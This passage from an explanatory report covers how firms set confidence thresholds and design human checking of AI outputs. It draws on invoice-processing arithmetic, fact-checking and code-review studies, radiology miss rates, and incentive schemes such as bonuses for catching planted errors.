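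When Gurram used the same fields to train the score and to choose the threshold, the accepted fields had an average error rate of 12.7%, and the rate exceeded the limit in 38 of 40 random divisions of the data. The score was partly overfitted to those fields, so it performed better on them than on new ones. Using separate receipts for the two steps lowered the average error rate to 9.2%, but the share of fields accepted fell from 42% to 27%.

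Errors also clustered by receipt, so 1,000 fields provided only about as much evidence as 500 independent ones. A method that keeps to an error limit on average can still exceed it often. With all 13,859 fields, the corrected method accepted 32% at an average error rate of 9.6%, but its error rate exceeded the 10% limit in nearly half of the divisions. A stricter method, designed to keep to the limit with high probability despite the clustering, accepted only 6%.

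Gurram's answer key was too strict. When three people audited the accepted fields without knowing how the program had marked them, they put the error rate at 1.3%. A firm that sets its threshold using such a key will pay for many unnecessary checks.

Thresholds can also go out of date. If a model update raised the error rate of the invoice firm's safe invoices from 1% to 5%, leaving them unchecked would cost $16,000 a month more than checking them. The firm should therefore keep checking a sample of them to detect such a change.

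### How much review the scores saved

Ahuja also used the tests of financial document work to estimate the review share. Each model did each kind of work in three setups, giving 72 configurations, each run three times, and 5,093 scored elements. In the plain setup, the model just did the task. In the second, it also cited a source passage and stated its confidence for each element. The third added a pass in which the model checked its work against the source.

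Ahuja then calculated how many elements a reviewer would have to inspect, starting with those with the lowest confidence, to leave at most 1% of them wrong. Ahuja chose each threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. For comparison, the table also shows the share a reviewer would inspect if the thresholds were chosen after the errors were known.

| Setup | Review share, threshold set in advance | Review share, threshold chosen with hindsight | Configurations that kept to the 1% limit | Response time |
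|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100% | 38% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and confidence | 49% | 40% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| Citations, confidence and self-check | 44% | 47% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

The 100% for the plain setup follows from the method, because without scores there is no threshold to set, so the reviewer inspects everything and the limit always holds. A firm could, for example, learn from a random sample that copying fixed fields, where the models made no errors, did not need a full check. For a firm that already samples each kind of work, confidence scores would save less than the table suggests.

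Ahuja concludes that picking the threshold in hindsight understates the review share by a factor of about 2.7, but that figure comes from the plain setup, which had no scores. With citations and confidence, the gap is only between 40% and 49%. That still matters to anyone reading a vendor's claims, because a vendor can easily pick the threshold after seeing the results.

The self-check probably saved less review than it seems to have. Its review share was lower with a preset threshold than with one chosen in hindsight, most likely because the preset thresholds let too many errors through in some configurations. Ahuja writes that only the self-checking setup broke the 1% limit, but the table shows that the second setup also broke it in three of 20 configurations. The difference between 17 and 16 configurations could easily be chance.

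The study repeated the same inputs, so its 5,093 elements provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent ones. Ahuja also found one wrong answer in the key, which had caused two correct models to be marked wrong. It seems safest to conclude that stated confidence can cut the share of outputs that need review by about half on some document work, and that roughly one preset threshold in six or seven will fail. At $2 a check, cutting that share to 49% would save the invoice firm $10,200 a month, so it could afford to test its threshold on several hundred fresh invoices first.

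### When people are less accurate than the AI

Sending an output to a person helps only if the person improves it. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with fact-checking. Participants in an online experiment judged whether statements based on Wikipedia pages were true. They could search the web and earned more for accurate answers. GPT-4o, working without web access, estimated the probability that each statement was true. The researchers calibrated these estimates by sorting them into 200 bands and replacing each estimate with the share of statements in its band that were true.

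In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and saw the AI's probability for each one. When that probability was 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they must have known or found something it did not reflect. But when it was below 33% or above 69%, people would have been right more often if they had copied the AI. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that the best policy was to use the AI's answer for those statements and send the rest to people. They tested this policy and four others in a second stage. The next table shows the accuracy of all five and of the AI alone.

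| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI help | 68.9% |
| People, who see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, who see one of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people who see its probability | 74.9% |

Letting the AI decide the cases where it was confident raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9% and cut the average human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability on the remaining cases added only 0.2 percentage points, which could be chance, so most of the benefit came from choosing whether the AI or a person decided each case.

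In this policy, people take over only when the AI has at least about a one in three chance of being wrong, compared with 2.5% at the invoice firm. The thresholds differ mainly because the fact-checkers were often wrong and overruled many correct answers. A clerk who can compare an amount with the original invoice should make far fewer such mistakes. The experiment also aimed for the highest accuracy without counting the cost of people's time. A firm that paid for that time would send even fewer statements to people.

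Participants mostly did worse than the AI on confident cases because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that removing this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, whereas getting people to weight the AI's probability properly would add only 0.1. The participants were members of the public, and professionals may behave differently. The paper cites earlier work in which radiologists judged their own information well but gave too little weight to the AI.

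People also made less effort when they saw the AI's probability than when they had no AI help. Agarwal and colleagues put the drop at 9% to 11%. People used outside sources for 63% of statements, down from 69%, and their average time fell from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds, which is closer to 8%. The lower effort barely affected people's own judgement overall, but harmed it more on statements that the AI rated as probably false.

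The August 2026 version of the paper estimates how the best policy would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026. With web access, Sol was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements. The best policy would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its accuracy gain over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. If people decided every case with Sol's help, accuracy would be 83.0%, lower than with Sol alone.

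Reviewing also improves fewer answers per hour with Sol than with GPT-4o. For every 1,000 statements, people working with GPT-4o would review 455 to get 23 more right, or about 20 reviews for each extra right answer. People working with Sol would review 139 to get four more right, or about 35 reviews for each. At 44 seconds per review, one extra right answer takes about 15 minutes with GPT-4o and about 25 with Sol.

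The researchers did not rerun the experiment with Sol, so the estimate for Sol assumes that people would respond to its probabilities as they did to GPT-4o's. Errors in the answer key also affect this estimate. When the researchers examined 20 of Sol's apparent errors, they traced 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels. Sol's accuracy is therefore probably higher than 86.4%, and bad labels could hide or create a gain as small as the 0.4 points from involving people.

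### When checkers run out of time

The invoice firm's threshold assumes that it can buy as many checks as it wants at $2 each. Often it can't, because trained clerks are scarce or the work has to be finished by a deadline. The firm should then rank its invoices by the expected loss that a check avoids per minute:

pd(L − r) / minutes per check

The clerk starts at the top and stops when the time runs out. Suppose a $2 check takes four minutes of a clerk's time at 50 cents a minute. The table gives the formula's results for four types of invoice, including two new ones, with a detection rate of 80% for all four.

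| Invoice | Chance of error | Saving from a caught error | Minutes per check | Expected loss avoided per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, very large payment | 1% | $5,000 | 4 | $10.00 |
| Risky, ordinary | 21% | $100 | 4 | $4.20 |
| Risky, many pages | 21% | $100 | 20 | $0.84 |
| Safe, ordinary | 1% | $100 | 4 | $0.20 |

The clerk should check the very large payments first, although they are 21 times less likely to be wrong than the risky ones. Ranking payments by confidence score alone would put the very large ones near the bottom of the list.

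When checking time is limited, an extra minute is worth the losses it would avoid. Suppose the firm has only the original 8,000 safe and 2,000 risky invoices, and the clerk has 100 hours a month, enough to check 1,500 of the risky ones. Another minute would avoid $4.20 in losses, while the clerk's pay is 50 cents a minute. Leaving the other 500 risky invoices unchecked costs the firm $7,400 a month, net of the pay it saves. The firm should buy more hours until the clerk can check all 2,000, which takes about 133 hours. After that, only safe invoices remain, and a minute spent on them avoids 20 cents in losses, less than the clerk's pay.

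The price of a minute replaces the clerk's pay in the break-even formula. If a minute is worth $2 because the clerk could put it to better use, a four-minute check effectively costs $8, and the threshold for an ordinary invoice rises from 2.5% to 10%. Managers can use the same price to compare departments. If a minute of checking avoids $4 of losses in one office and 50 cents in another, they should move clerks to the first.

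Busy checkers should also shorten their checks. In Lijo's example, the best checking time at a 5% error rate was about nine minutes. If the checker's time were twice as valuable, the best checking time would be a little over five minutes, and the share of errors caught would fall from 83% to 66%.

Delays become a problem before the checkers are fully busy. Outputs arrive unevenly and some take longer to check, so a queue forms even when the checker could handle the average load. If arrivals and checking times both vary randomly, a standard formula for one checker gives the average wait before a check starts:

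average checking time × u / (1 − u)

Here u is the share of the time that the checker is busy. The table assumes four-minute checks.

| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 76 minutes |
| 99% | 6.6 hours |

When a checker is busy 90% of the time, a 10% increase in the number of outputs makes the wait 11 times as long. If outputs arrive faster than the checker can handle them, the queue grows until someone adds checkers, shortens the checks or lets outputs through unchecked. An office that pays invoices within 30 days can ignore a wait of a few hours. In software development, a colleague may be unable to continue until the review is done, so it can be worth paying for reviewers to have some idle time.

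### Code review under a doubled load

AI has increased the amount of code faster than the number of people who can review it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the software platform GitHub as they adopted successive AI tools. With all the tools combined, developers recorded 180% more sets of code changes and opened about 2.5 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues review before merging them into the main code. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%.

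Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to bottlenecks in the later stages, where people review and release the code. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and this later human effort. A value below 1 means that more code is a poor substitute for human effort, and even unlimited code would increase finished software by only a limited amount.

The pattern fits a shortage of reviewers but doesn't prove one. A release can contain more changes than before, and some of the extra code may not have been worth releasing. Total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four app marketplaces the paper examines. The paper measures quality only indirectly, through ratings and downloads.

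*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) observed reviews directly, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. By then, total pull requests had grown to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before.

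| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | 19% | 84% |

The share of pull requests that received written comments fell from 39% to 21%, but the total tripled, so about 1.7 times as many received them. The typical reviewer kept writing comments on about three a month and approved twice as many without comment. The number of pull requests that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. Reviewers can read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment, so the smaller share with comments does not necessarily mean that they read less.

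Delays rose as the load grew. At the peak in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took at least 66 hours from start to finish. Among pull requests that received a written comment, that threshold was about 63 hours before the increase, about 114 at its peak, and about 73 in 2026. Delays across the whole company came down again because more changes skipped this kind of review. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can go through without human review. Ranking changes by expected loss per minute of review would do this, because it would place a change to the payment system far above a spelling correction.

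Developers elsewhere report similar pressure. Most respondents to the survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) said that pull requests written by AI had increased how much they had to review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that the extra load can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Developers who used AI to help review did not find it easier to keep up, although heavily loaded teams may have been more likely to adopt such tools. One company, StrongDM, has instructed its AI agents that people must not review the code.

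It is hard to tell whether the thinner reviews at the company in He and colleagues' study did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

A reversal, however, happens only after someone has noticed a fault and decided to undo the whole change. Counting reversals therefore misses faults that developers repair with a further change, security holes that nobody has found, and code that works but will be expensive to maintain. It also treats a day-long outage the same as a misplaced button. Reversals per developer rose to about 1.4 times their earlier level, and even if the share of faulty changes stayed constant, three times as many changes would contain about three times as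 many faults. The company could measure the effect more directly by having experienced developers carefully review a random sample of the changes that no person had looked at.

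## How many errors human checkers catch

So far the invoice firm's clerk has caught 80% of wrong invoices whatever the error rate. A firm can't easily test this figure, because it rarely knows about the errors its checkers missed. Studies of radiologists and laboratory volunteers avoid this problem, because the researchers know the right answers in advance. These studies suggest that people catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare, so a firm's checking may get worse when it buys a better model.

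### The low-prevalence effect

In 2005 the psychologists Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect and have since found it in searches for road hazards, weapons in luggage and skin lesions.

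Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancers are rare. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at an urban hospital. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to only about 1%. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a single session, so half the mammograms they saw showed cancer.

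| | Normal work, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases marked as abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The radiologists missed 15 of the 50 cancers (30%) during normal work. In the test session, all six readers found the same seven of these 15, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the cancers were visible. With only 50 cancers, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from about 18% to 45%.

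The two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. In the test session, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient would suffer from a false alarm. Evans and colleagues argue that this difference should have narrowed the gap, because radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where the patients seemed real. The researchers could not run a cleaner comparison, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

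Miss rates can be much higher than this. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained volunteers missed 40% or more of targets in some experiments where at most one image in ten contained a target, and cites a miss rate of up to 95% for airport baggage screeners. The screeners' rate is weak evidence about the effect of rarity alone, because people who smuggle weapons try to hide them.

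Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attributed most misses to wandering attention after an experiment with 60 members of the public. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tracked the eyes of 32 students searching for rare letters. The students missed 32% of the targets in the ordinary condition. In more than half of these misses they never looked at the target, and in the rest they looked at it without recognising it. A clerk can fail in the same two ways, by skipping a field or by reading a wrong total and accepting it.

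People may also need stronger evidence before they report something rare, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections. This can be sensible. For example, an invoice clerk whose false alarms are expensive should query fewer invoices as the model makes fewer errors. The radiologists' false alarms fell at low prevalence, though the difference could be due to chance.

The obvious remedies have mostly had disappointing results. Becker and colleagues report that the effect persisted when people were forced to wait before answering and when they were shown which parts of an image they had not looked at. Results for adding a second reader are mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites evidence that when one searcher misses a rare target, the other tends to miss it too. Even if two clerks made independent mistakes and each caught half of the wrong invoices,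 the second would catch only a quarter of the original errors. At $2 a check, the second check would be worth its cost only at error rates above 8%.

### What a falling detection rate does to the threshold

If the invoice clerk's detection rate fell from 80% to 50%, the break-even error rate would rise from 2.5% to 4%. Suppose the firm replaces its model, which gets 5% of invoices wrong, with one that gets 3% wrong. The table compares the results if the clerk's detection rate stays at 80% and if it falls to 50%.

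| Error rate | Detection rate | Errors that escape a full check | Cost per invoice, full check | Cost per invoice, no checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 100 | $3.10 | $5.10 |
| 3% | 80% | 60 | $2.66 | $3.06 |
| 3% | 50% | 150 | $3.56 | $3.06 |

In the last row, more errors escape with the better model than with the old one, because the clerk misses half of 300 errors instead of a fifth of 500. The firm should stop checking, even though the 3% error rate is above the original threshold. The better model then saves only 4 cents per invoice, not the 44 cents the firm would expect if it assumed a constant detection rate. If the vendor charged an extra 10 cents per invoice for the new model, the firm would lose money by switching.

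A drop to 50% is larger than the one in the mammography study, where the detection rate fell from 88% to 70%, or by about a fifth. The same proportional fall would take the clerk from 80% to 64% and the threshold to 3.1%. The share of cases with cancer in that study also fell from half to one in a hundred, a far bigger change than a fall in the model's error rate from 5% to 3%. If a clerk already treats errors as rare at 5%, a further improvement in the model may reduce detection only slightly. Comparing a number with an original document is also a more definite task than finding a tumour. The firm should therefore measure its clerk's detection rate again after it changes models, instead of using a figure from radiology.

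### Paying checkers for accuracy

Checkers may miss errors because they are inattentive or because they decide that careful work is not worth the effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that a firm has to pay more for careful checking as its AI improves, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a summary written with the help of generative AI, lists three ways a rational firm might respond: delay adopting the AI, use it without oversight and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

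Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. A simple case illustrates their argument. Suppose the clerk's effort, e, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the share of errors the clerk catches. Suppose also that concentrating costs the clerk e²/2 dollars per invoice, on top of the time the firm already pays for. Catching 80% of the errors then costs the clerk 32 cents per invoice.

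The firm can't see effort, so it pays a bonus R for every invoice that is right after the check. An invoice ends up right if the AI got it right or if the clerk caught the error, so the clerk's expected gain is:

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

For each unit of extra effort, the clerk's expected bonus rises by Rp and the cost of effort rises by about e. The clerk adds effort until the two are equal, at e = Rp. To get an effort of 0.8, the firm has to offer a bonus of R = 0.8/p.

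| Error rate | Bonus per correct invoice | Expected bonus per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $16 | $15.84 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.84 |
| 0.1% | $800 | $799.84 |

The firm pays almost all of this money for invoices that the AI got right by itself. Even at an error rate of 5%, the bonus costs more than twice as much as entering the invoice by hand. Spot checks don't lower the expected payment, because if the firm inspects one finished invoice in ten and pays only for those, the bonus has to be ten times as large. Yin and colleagues prove that under any linear scheme of this kind, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

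A firm could also use a more complicated rule, such as a bonus that rises steeply near perfect accuracy. Yin and colleagues show that the expected payment still grows without limit, but perhaps much more slowly. If x is the share of outputs that are right after checking, the reward for a small improvement in x must be at least C/(1 − x), where C depends on the effort the firm wants. Adding up these rewards over all lower levels of accuracy gives a minimum expected payment, for a checker who is indifferent to risk, of:

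C × ln(1/(1 − x))

In the invoice example, C is 0.16. The minimum is $0.74 per invoice at an error rate of 5% and $1.36 at 0.1%. These are lower bounds, so a workable rule may cost more, but schemes far cheaper than the ones in the table could still be possible.

The proof also requires a single payment rule to sustain effort at every error rate, but a firm can rewrite its rule when it changes its model. Suppose the error rate is 0.1%, so the AI makes about ten errors a month, and the firm pays the clerk $5,000 in any month when the clerk misses at most two. The clerk does best by catching about 90% of the errors. The expected bonus is about $4,600 a month, or 46 cents per invoice.

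Such a target stops working when errors are so rare that most months have none. At one error in 100,000 invoices, the clerk would have a 90% chance of an error-free month without checking any invoices. A bonus for error-free months would have to be about $82,000 to keep the clerk's effort at 0.8. The target also requires the firm to find out about every error the clerk misses. Suppliers will complain if they are underpaid, but some won't report overpayments.

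Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, reach a related conclusion about whole jobs. In their model, careless work sometimes succeeds by luck, so a firm that wants careful work has to pay a wage for success of at least:

(cost of careful effort − cost of careless effort) / chance that careless work fails

If careful work costs the worker $10 a day more than careless work, and careless work fails one day in five, the firm must pay at least $50 for a successful day to make careful work worthwhile. Fahn and colleagues assume that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only slightly easier. If the difference grows to $15, the minimum payment rises to $75. The firm may then redesign the job around low effort and low pay, even if careful work would create more total value. Fahn and colleagues derive this from a model and do not measure how often firms do it. Their assumption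 about effort seems reasonable for drafting a report, where AI produces a passable draft immediately but someone still has to check it.

### Planting errors among the outputs

Yin and colleagues propose paying checkers for finding errors that the firm has planted. For a random share ρ of the tasks, the checker sees an AI output that the firm knows to be wrong, and earns a bonus b for correcting it. The checker can't tell which outputs these are, so has to look carefully at all of them. In the simple case, a unit of effort adds ρb to the expected bonus and costs the clerk e, so the clerk chooses:

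e = ρb

The AI's error rate no longer appears in the formula. If 2% of the invoices the clerk sees contain a planted error, a bonus of $40 produces an effort of 0.8. With a planting rate of 1%, the same effort would require a bonus of $80. The expected bonus is 64 cents per invoice in both cases. For checkers who dislike risk, b is the value they place on the bonus, which grows more slowly than the amount of money, so the firm should plant more errors and pay less for each.

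For a rough estimate of the full cost, suppose the firm in the illustration adds 200 invoices with planted errors each month and the clerk catches 160 of them, earning $6,400 in bonuses. If each planted invoice costs $5 to prepare and later remove, and $2 to check, that adds $1,400. The total is $7,800 a month, or 78 cents per real invoice, which raises the effective cost of a check to $2.78 and the break-even error rate to about 3.5%. If the clerk would catch only half of the errors without the bonus, the break-even rate without the scheme would be 4%, so the scheme is worth its cost. At a 5% error rate, it saves the firm about $7,200 a month.

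Planted errors also measure the detection rate. If the clerk catches 160 out of 200, the 95% interval runs from about 74% to 85%.

The method works only if the planted errors look like real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest that the firm either reuse old outputs in which the AI made a mistake that somebody corrected, or alter correct outputs. Old mistakes are the most realistic, but a firm with a good model has few of them. Altered outputs are easy to produce in large numbers, but the changes may be obvious, or so small that a careful checker would accept them. Realism matters less when finding an error takes much longer than correcting it, as in proofreading, because the clerk still has to read everything.

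If checkers can recognise some of the planted errors, their effort on the remaining items falls in proportion. Suppose the clerk learns to spot some of the planted invoices, perhaps by their old dates, and comes to believe that an ordinary-looking invoice has only a 1% chance of being planted. With a $40 bonus, effort on those invoices falls from 0.8 to 0.4. A clerk who could recognise every planted invoice would make no effort on the others. Evans and colleagues disguised their planted mammograms with fictitious names, birth dates and record numbers, and no radiologist reported recognising one. They also blocked the planted cases from receiving an official interpretation. The invoice firm would similarly have to make sure that a planted error the clerk missed never led to a payment.

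Yin and colleagues tested the scheme only on simulated checkers who labelled data for statistical estimates. The scheme cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80% with survey data and 70% with protein data. The simulated checkers followed the effort formula, so these savings depend on real people responding to bonuses in the same way. The scheme still beat the alternatives in one variation where the checkers made only a quarter to three-quarters of the predicted effort.

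### Evidence from radiology and airport security

Experiments with real people have mostly tested whether planted targets improve attention without a bonus. When Becker and colleagues added one planted target for every three ordinary images, students found 75.6% of the real targets, up from 68.0%. A gain of that size would cost the invoice firm more than it saved, because the clerk would have to check about 3,300 extra invoices a month, at a cost of about $6,700, to catch 38 more errors worth $3,800. The bonus scheme needs far fewer planted errors because it relies on the reward.

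The benefit was also limited to the type of target planted. In another of their experiments, students looked for both Ts and Os. When all the planted targets were Ts, the students found more of the real Ts but no more of the real Os. If a firm plants only misread totals, its clerks may therefore learn to check totals but still overlook a wrong bank account. The firm should plant every type of error that matters, especially the expensive ones.

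More detections can also come with more false alarms. Chen and Howe compared planted targets with double reading in two small laboratory experiments imitating breast screening. They told volunteers that they were planting targets, which raised the share of images containing a target to 44%. In the first experiment, volunteers took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image had no target when targets were planted, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. In the second, which used blobs resembling tumours, both hits and false alarms increased. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that volunteers had become better at telling targets from harmless shapes, and advised against a clinical trial. But the volunteers were not radiologists, and Chen and Howe cite two earlier studies, of baggage screeners and of specialists who examine cervical cells, in which short bursts of frequent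 targets with feedback improved this ability.

Airports already plant errors on a large scale. Becker and colleagues explain that many countries require a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners who spot one learn immediately that it was fictitious, and those whose monthly scores fall below a set standard have to take more training. The system thus uses a penalty instead of a bonus. It is mainly meant for training and monitoring, though Becker and colleagues say it may also help screeners find real threats. An airport can measure how many fictitious guns its screeners catch, but it rarely learns about the real ones they missed.

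### When workers stop checking

*Delegation and Verification Under AI*, by Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, models when a worker will stop checking AI output. The worker weighs what they personally gain from success and lose from failure against the effort of each option. The employer has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the effort, so the worker's best choice may be bad for the employer.

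In the paper's numerical example, the worker gains 8 units from a success and loses 6 from a failure. The AI succeeds 65% of the time and the worker 75%. The results below come from solving the model for a worker who loses 2.5 units by doing the task by hand. Checking ability is a parameter that determines how many errors a given amount of effort catches.

| Checking ability | Checking effort, from 0 to 1 | Errors caught | Success rate |
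|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 23% | 71% |
| 0.20 | 0.15 | 6% | 66% |
| 0.17 | 0 | 0% | 65% |

A worker with an ability of 0.17 would catch about 14% of the errors by making as much effort as the best checker in the table, but catches none because checking no longer seems worth the trouble. A modest difference in ability therefore leads to a large difference in the share of errors caught. A better AI also raises the ability needed to make checking worthwhile. If the AI succeeded 90% of the time, even the worker with an ability of 0.30 would stop checking, although the success rate would still be higher than before.

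The change from manual work to AI is more abrupt, and it can make results worse. Suppose a worker cannot check AI output, and doing the task by hand costs 1.25 units. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, the worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 67%, the worker hands it the task, and the success rate falls from 75% to 67%. The employer could prevent this by paying the worker an extra 1.7 units for each success, which would cost less than the lost quality under the illustration's values.

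Huang and colleagues also fit the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases with and without AI, and they calculate that the clinician caught 9.3% of the AI's errors. A reading counted as a success only if it matched the experts on all 14 conditions. The AI succeeded in 14 cases and the clinician with AI in 15, so the 9.3% estimate depends on a net difference of one case and deserves almost no weight.

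Fabrizio Dell'Acqua found in an experiment with professional recruiters that a better AI can lead to worse decisions (described in Ethan Mollick's *Co-Intelligence*, quoted in Collins 2024, *Human-AI collaboration*). The 181 recruiters judged the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants, using data from an international test of adult skills. Those with a high-quality AI became careless, overlooked some excellent applicants and made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI or none. This goes further than the low-prevalence effect, because the recruiters' loss of effort outweighed the AI's advantage. But the fact-checkers studied by Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky made only about a tenth less effort when they saw the AI's estimate, and became more accurate.

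Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* describes the economist Susan Athey's argument that an imperfect AI may work best when it makes enough bad decisions to keep people trying. For most firms, planting errors in the AI's outputs would be a safer way to do this. The firm can remove any planted errors that people miss because it knows where they are, but the extra errors a worse model makes go into use if people miss them.

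Over a longer period, checkers may also lose the skill to recognise an error. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models a worker who learns from cases in which the AI fails and forgets when the AI does the work. To keep the worker's skill constant, the share of cases the worker must handle without relying on the AI is:

forgetting rate / (learning rate × error rate + forgetting rate)

If the learning rate is 20 times the forgetting rate, the worker has to handle 50% of cases when the AI's error rate is 5%, and 83% when it is 1%. For radiology, the paper gives a share above 90%.

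These results depend heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. The paper also covers the case where people learn something from checking correct outputs. The required share then still rises as the AI improves, unless people learn equally from both, but the rise can be very small. If people learn half as much from a correct output as from a failure, the required share in the same example goes from 8.7% at a 5% error rate to 9.0% at 1%. Radiologists probably do learn something from correct readings, and an invoice clerk who compares two numbers has little skill to lose.

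### Liability and professional norms

The payment theorems assume that a firm can reward a checker but not fine one. If fines are allowed, the problem largely disappears. In the invoice example, a fine of 0.8/p for each escaped error would produce the same effort as the bonus for correct invoices. The fine would be $16 at a 5% error rate and $800 at 0.1%, but the clerk would pay the larger fine less often, so the expected cost would be 16 cents per invoice at both rates. An extra wage of 48 cents per invoice would cover the fines and the clerk's effort, and the firm would get back 16 cents of it in fines, on average.

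Few employers could fine a clerk $800 for one wrong invoice. Professionals who are personally accountable for their work, such as lawyers facing court sanctions, come closer to facing such a penalty. As with firms, liability is a weaker incentive when errors go unnoticed or the person responsible can't afford to pay. People who dislike risk will also want higher pay for bearing it.

A firm can also reward workers for checking if it can observe whether they do. Huang and colleagues find that such rewards lead more workers to verify AI output. The invoice firm could record whether the clerk opened each original document. It could then identify a clerk who approved everything without looking, but it could not tell whether a clerk who opened a document had read it.

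Professional norms help if they concern the work itself. A clerk who would be ashamed to sign an unread invoice has the same reason to read it at any error rate. Satisfaction in catching errors is a weaker motive as the model improves, because, as with the bonus, there are fewer errors to catch. According to Wharton's summary, norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. They do seem to have some effect, since *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an improvement from people's own motivation, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports one from rewards.

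The radiologists in the mammography study had strong norms, long training and apparently real patients, but still missed 30% of the cancers. Good motives can keep a checker from skipping the work, but rare errors are still harder to see than common ones.

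## Automated checks and where to place them

A program applies the same rule to the ten-thousandth invoice as to the first, so its detection rate does not fall when errors are rare. It also costs far less than a clerk. But most automated checks test only part of what makes an output right, so a firm has to know which part before it decides what people can stop checking.

### What each kind of check establishes

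| Check | What a pass establishes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format rule | The output has the right form | A plausible value, such as $1,680 instead of $1,860 |
| Consistency test | Parts of the output agree with each other or with other records | Anything outside the comparison, such as a bank account number |
| Software test | The code gives the expected results on the chosen inputs | Other inputs, or the expected results themselves |
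| Second model | Another model reports no error | Errors that both models overlook |
| Machine-checked proof | A stated property follows from stated assumptions | The statement or the assumptions |

Format rules take almost no resources to run and rarely flag a correct output, but they miss a misread total because it is still a number in the right field. Adding up the lines of the invoice catches many misread totals, but it also flags correct invoices with a discount that the program doesn't account for. John D. Cook's *Automation and Validation* (2025) describes consistency tests as necessary but not sufficient. Some problems have a certificate, which is stronger than a consistency test and makes an answer easy to verify however hard it was to find. For example, two factors prove that a large number is not prime, and a computer can multiply them in an instant.

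A proof assistant, such as Lean or Rocq, checks every step of a formal proof and rejects the proof if any step is wrong. Such proofs are slow and expensive for people to write, but an AI can supply one with its answer. Cook thinks a user is far more likely to prove the wrong thing than to be misled by a bug in the proof assistant. While working for Amazon's drone programme, Cook examined collision-avoidance software whose formal proof assumed, among other things, that both aircraft flew at exactly constant velocity and at exactly the same altitude.

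Simpler checks can have the same problem. If a manager asks for a late fee after 30 days, but an AI writes both the code and the tests for 30 working days, the code will pass every test. Someone should therefore review the rule itself, which is cheap because one review covers every output. Three hours of a clerk's time cost the invoice firm $90, or about one cent for each of a month's 10,000 invoices.

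### A cheap check before the clerk

Suppose the invoice firm buys a machine check that costs $0.02 per invoice, catches 60% of errors and flags 5% of correct invoices. It flags 300 of the 500 wrong invoices and 475 of the 9,500 correct ones. The clerk reviews only these 775 invoices, or 7.75% of the total, and catches 80% of the errors among them.

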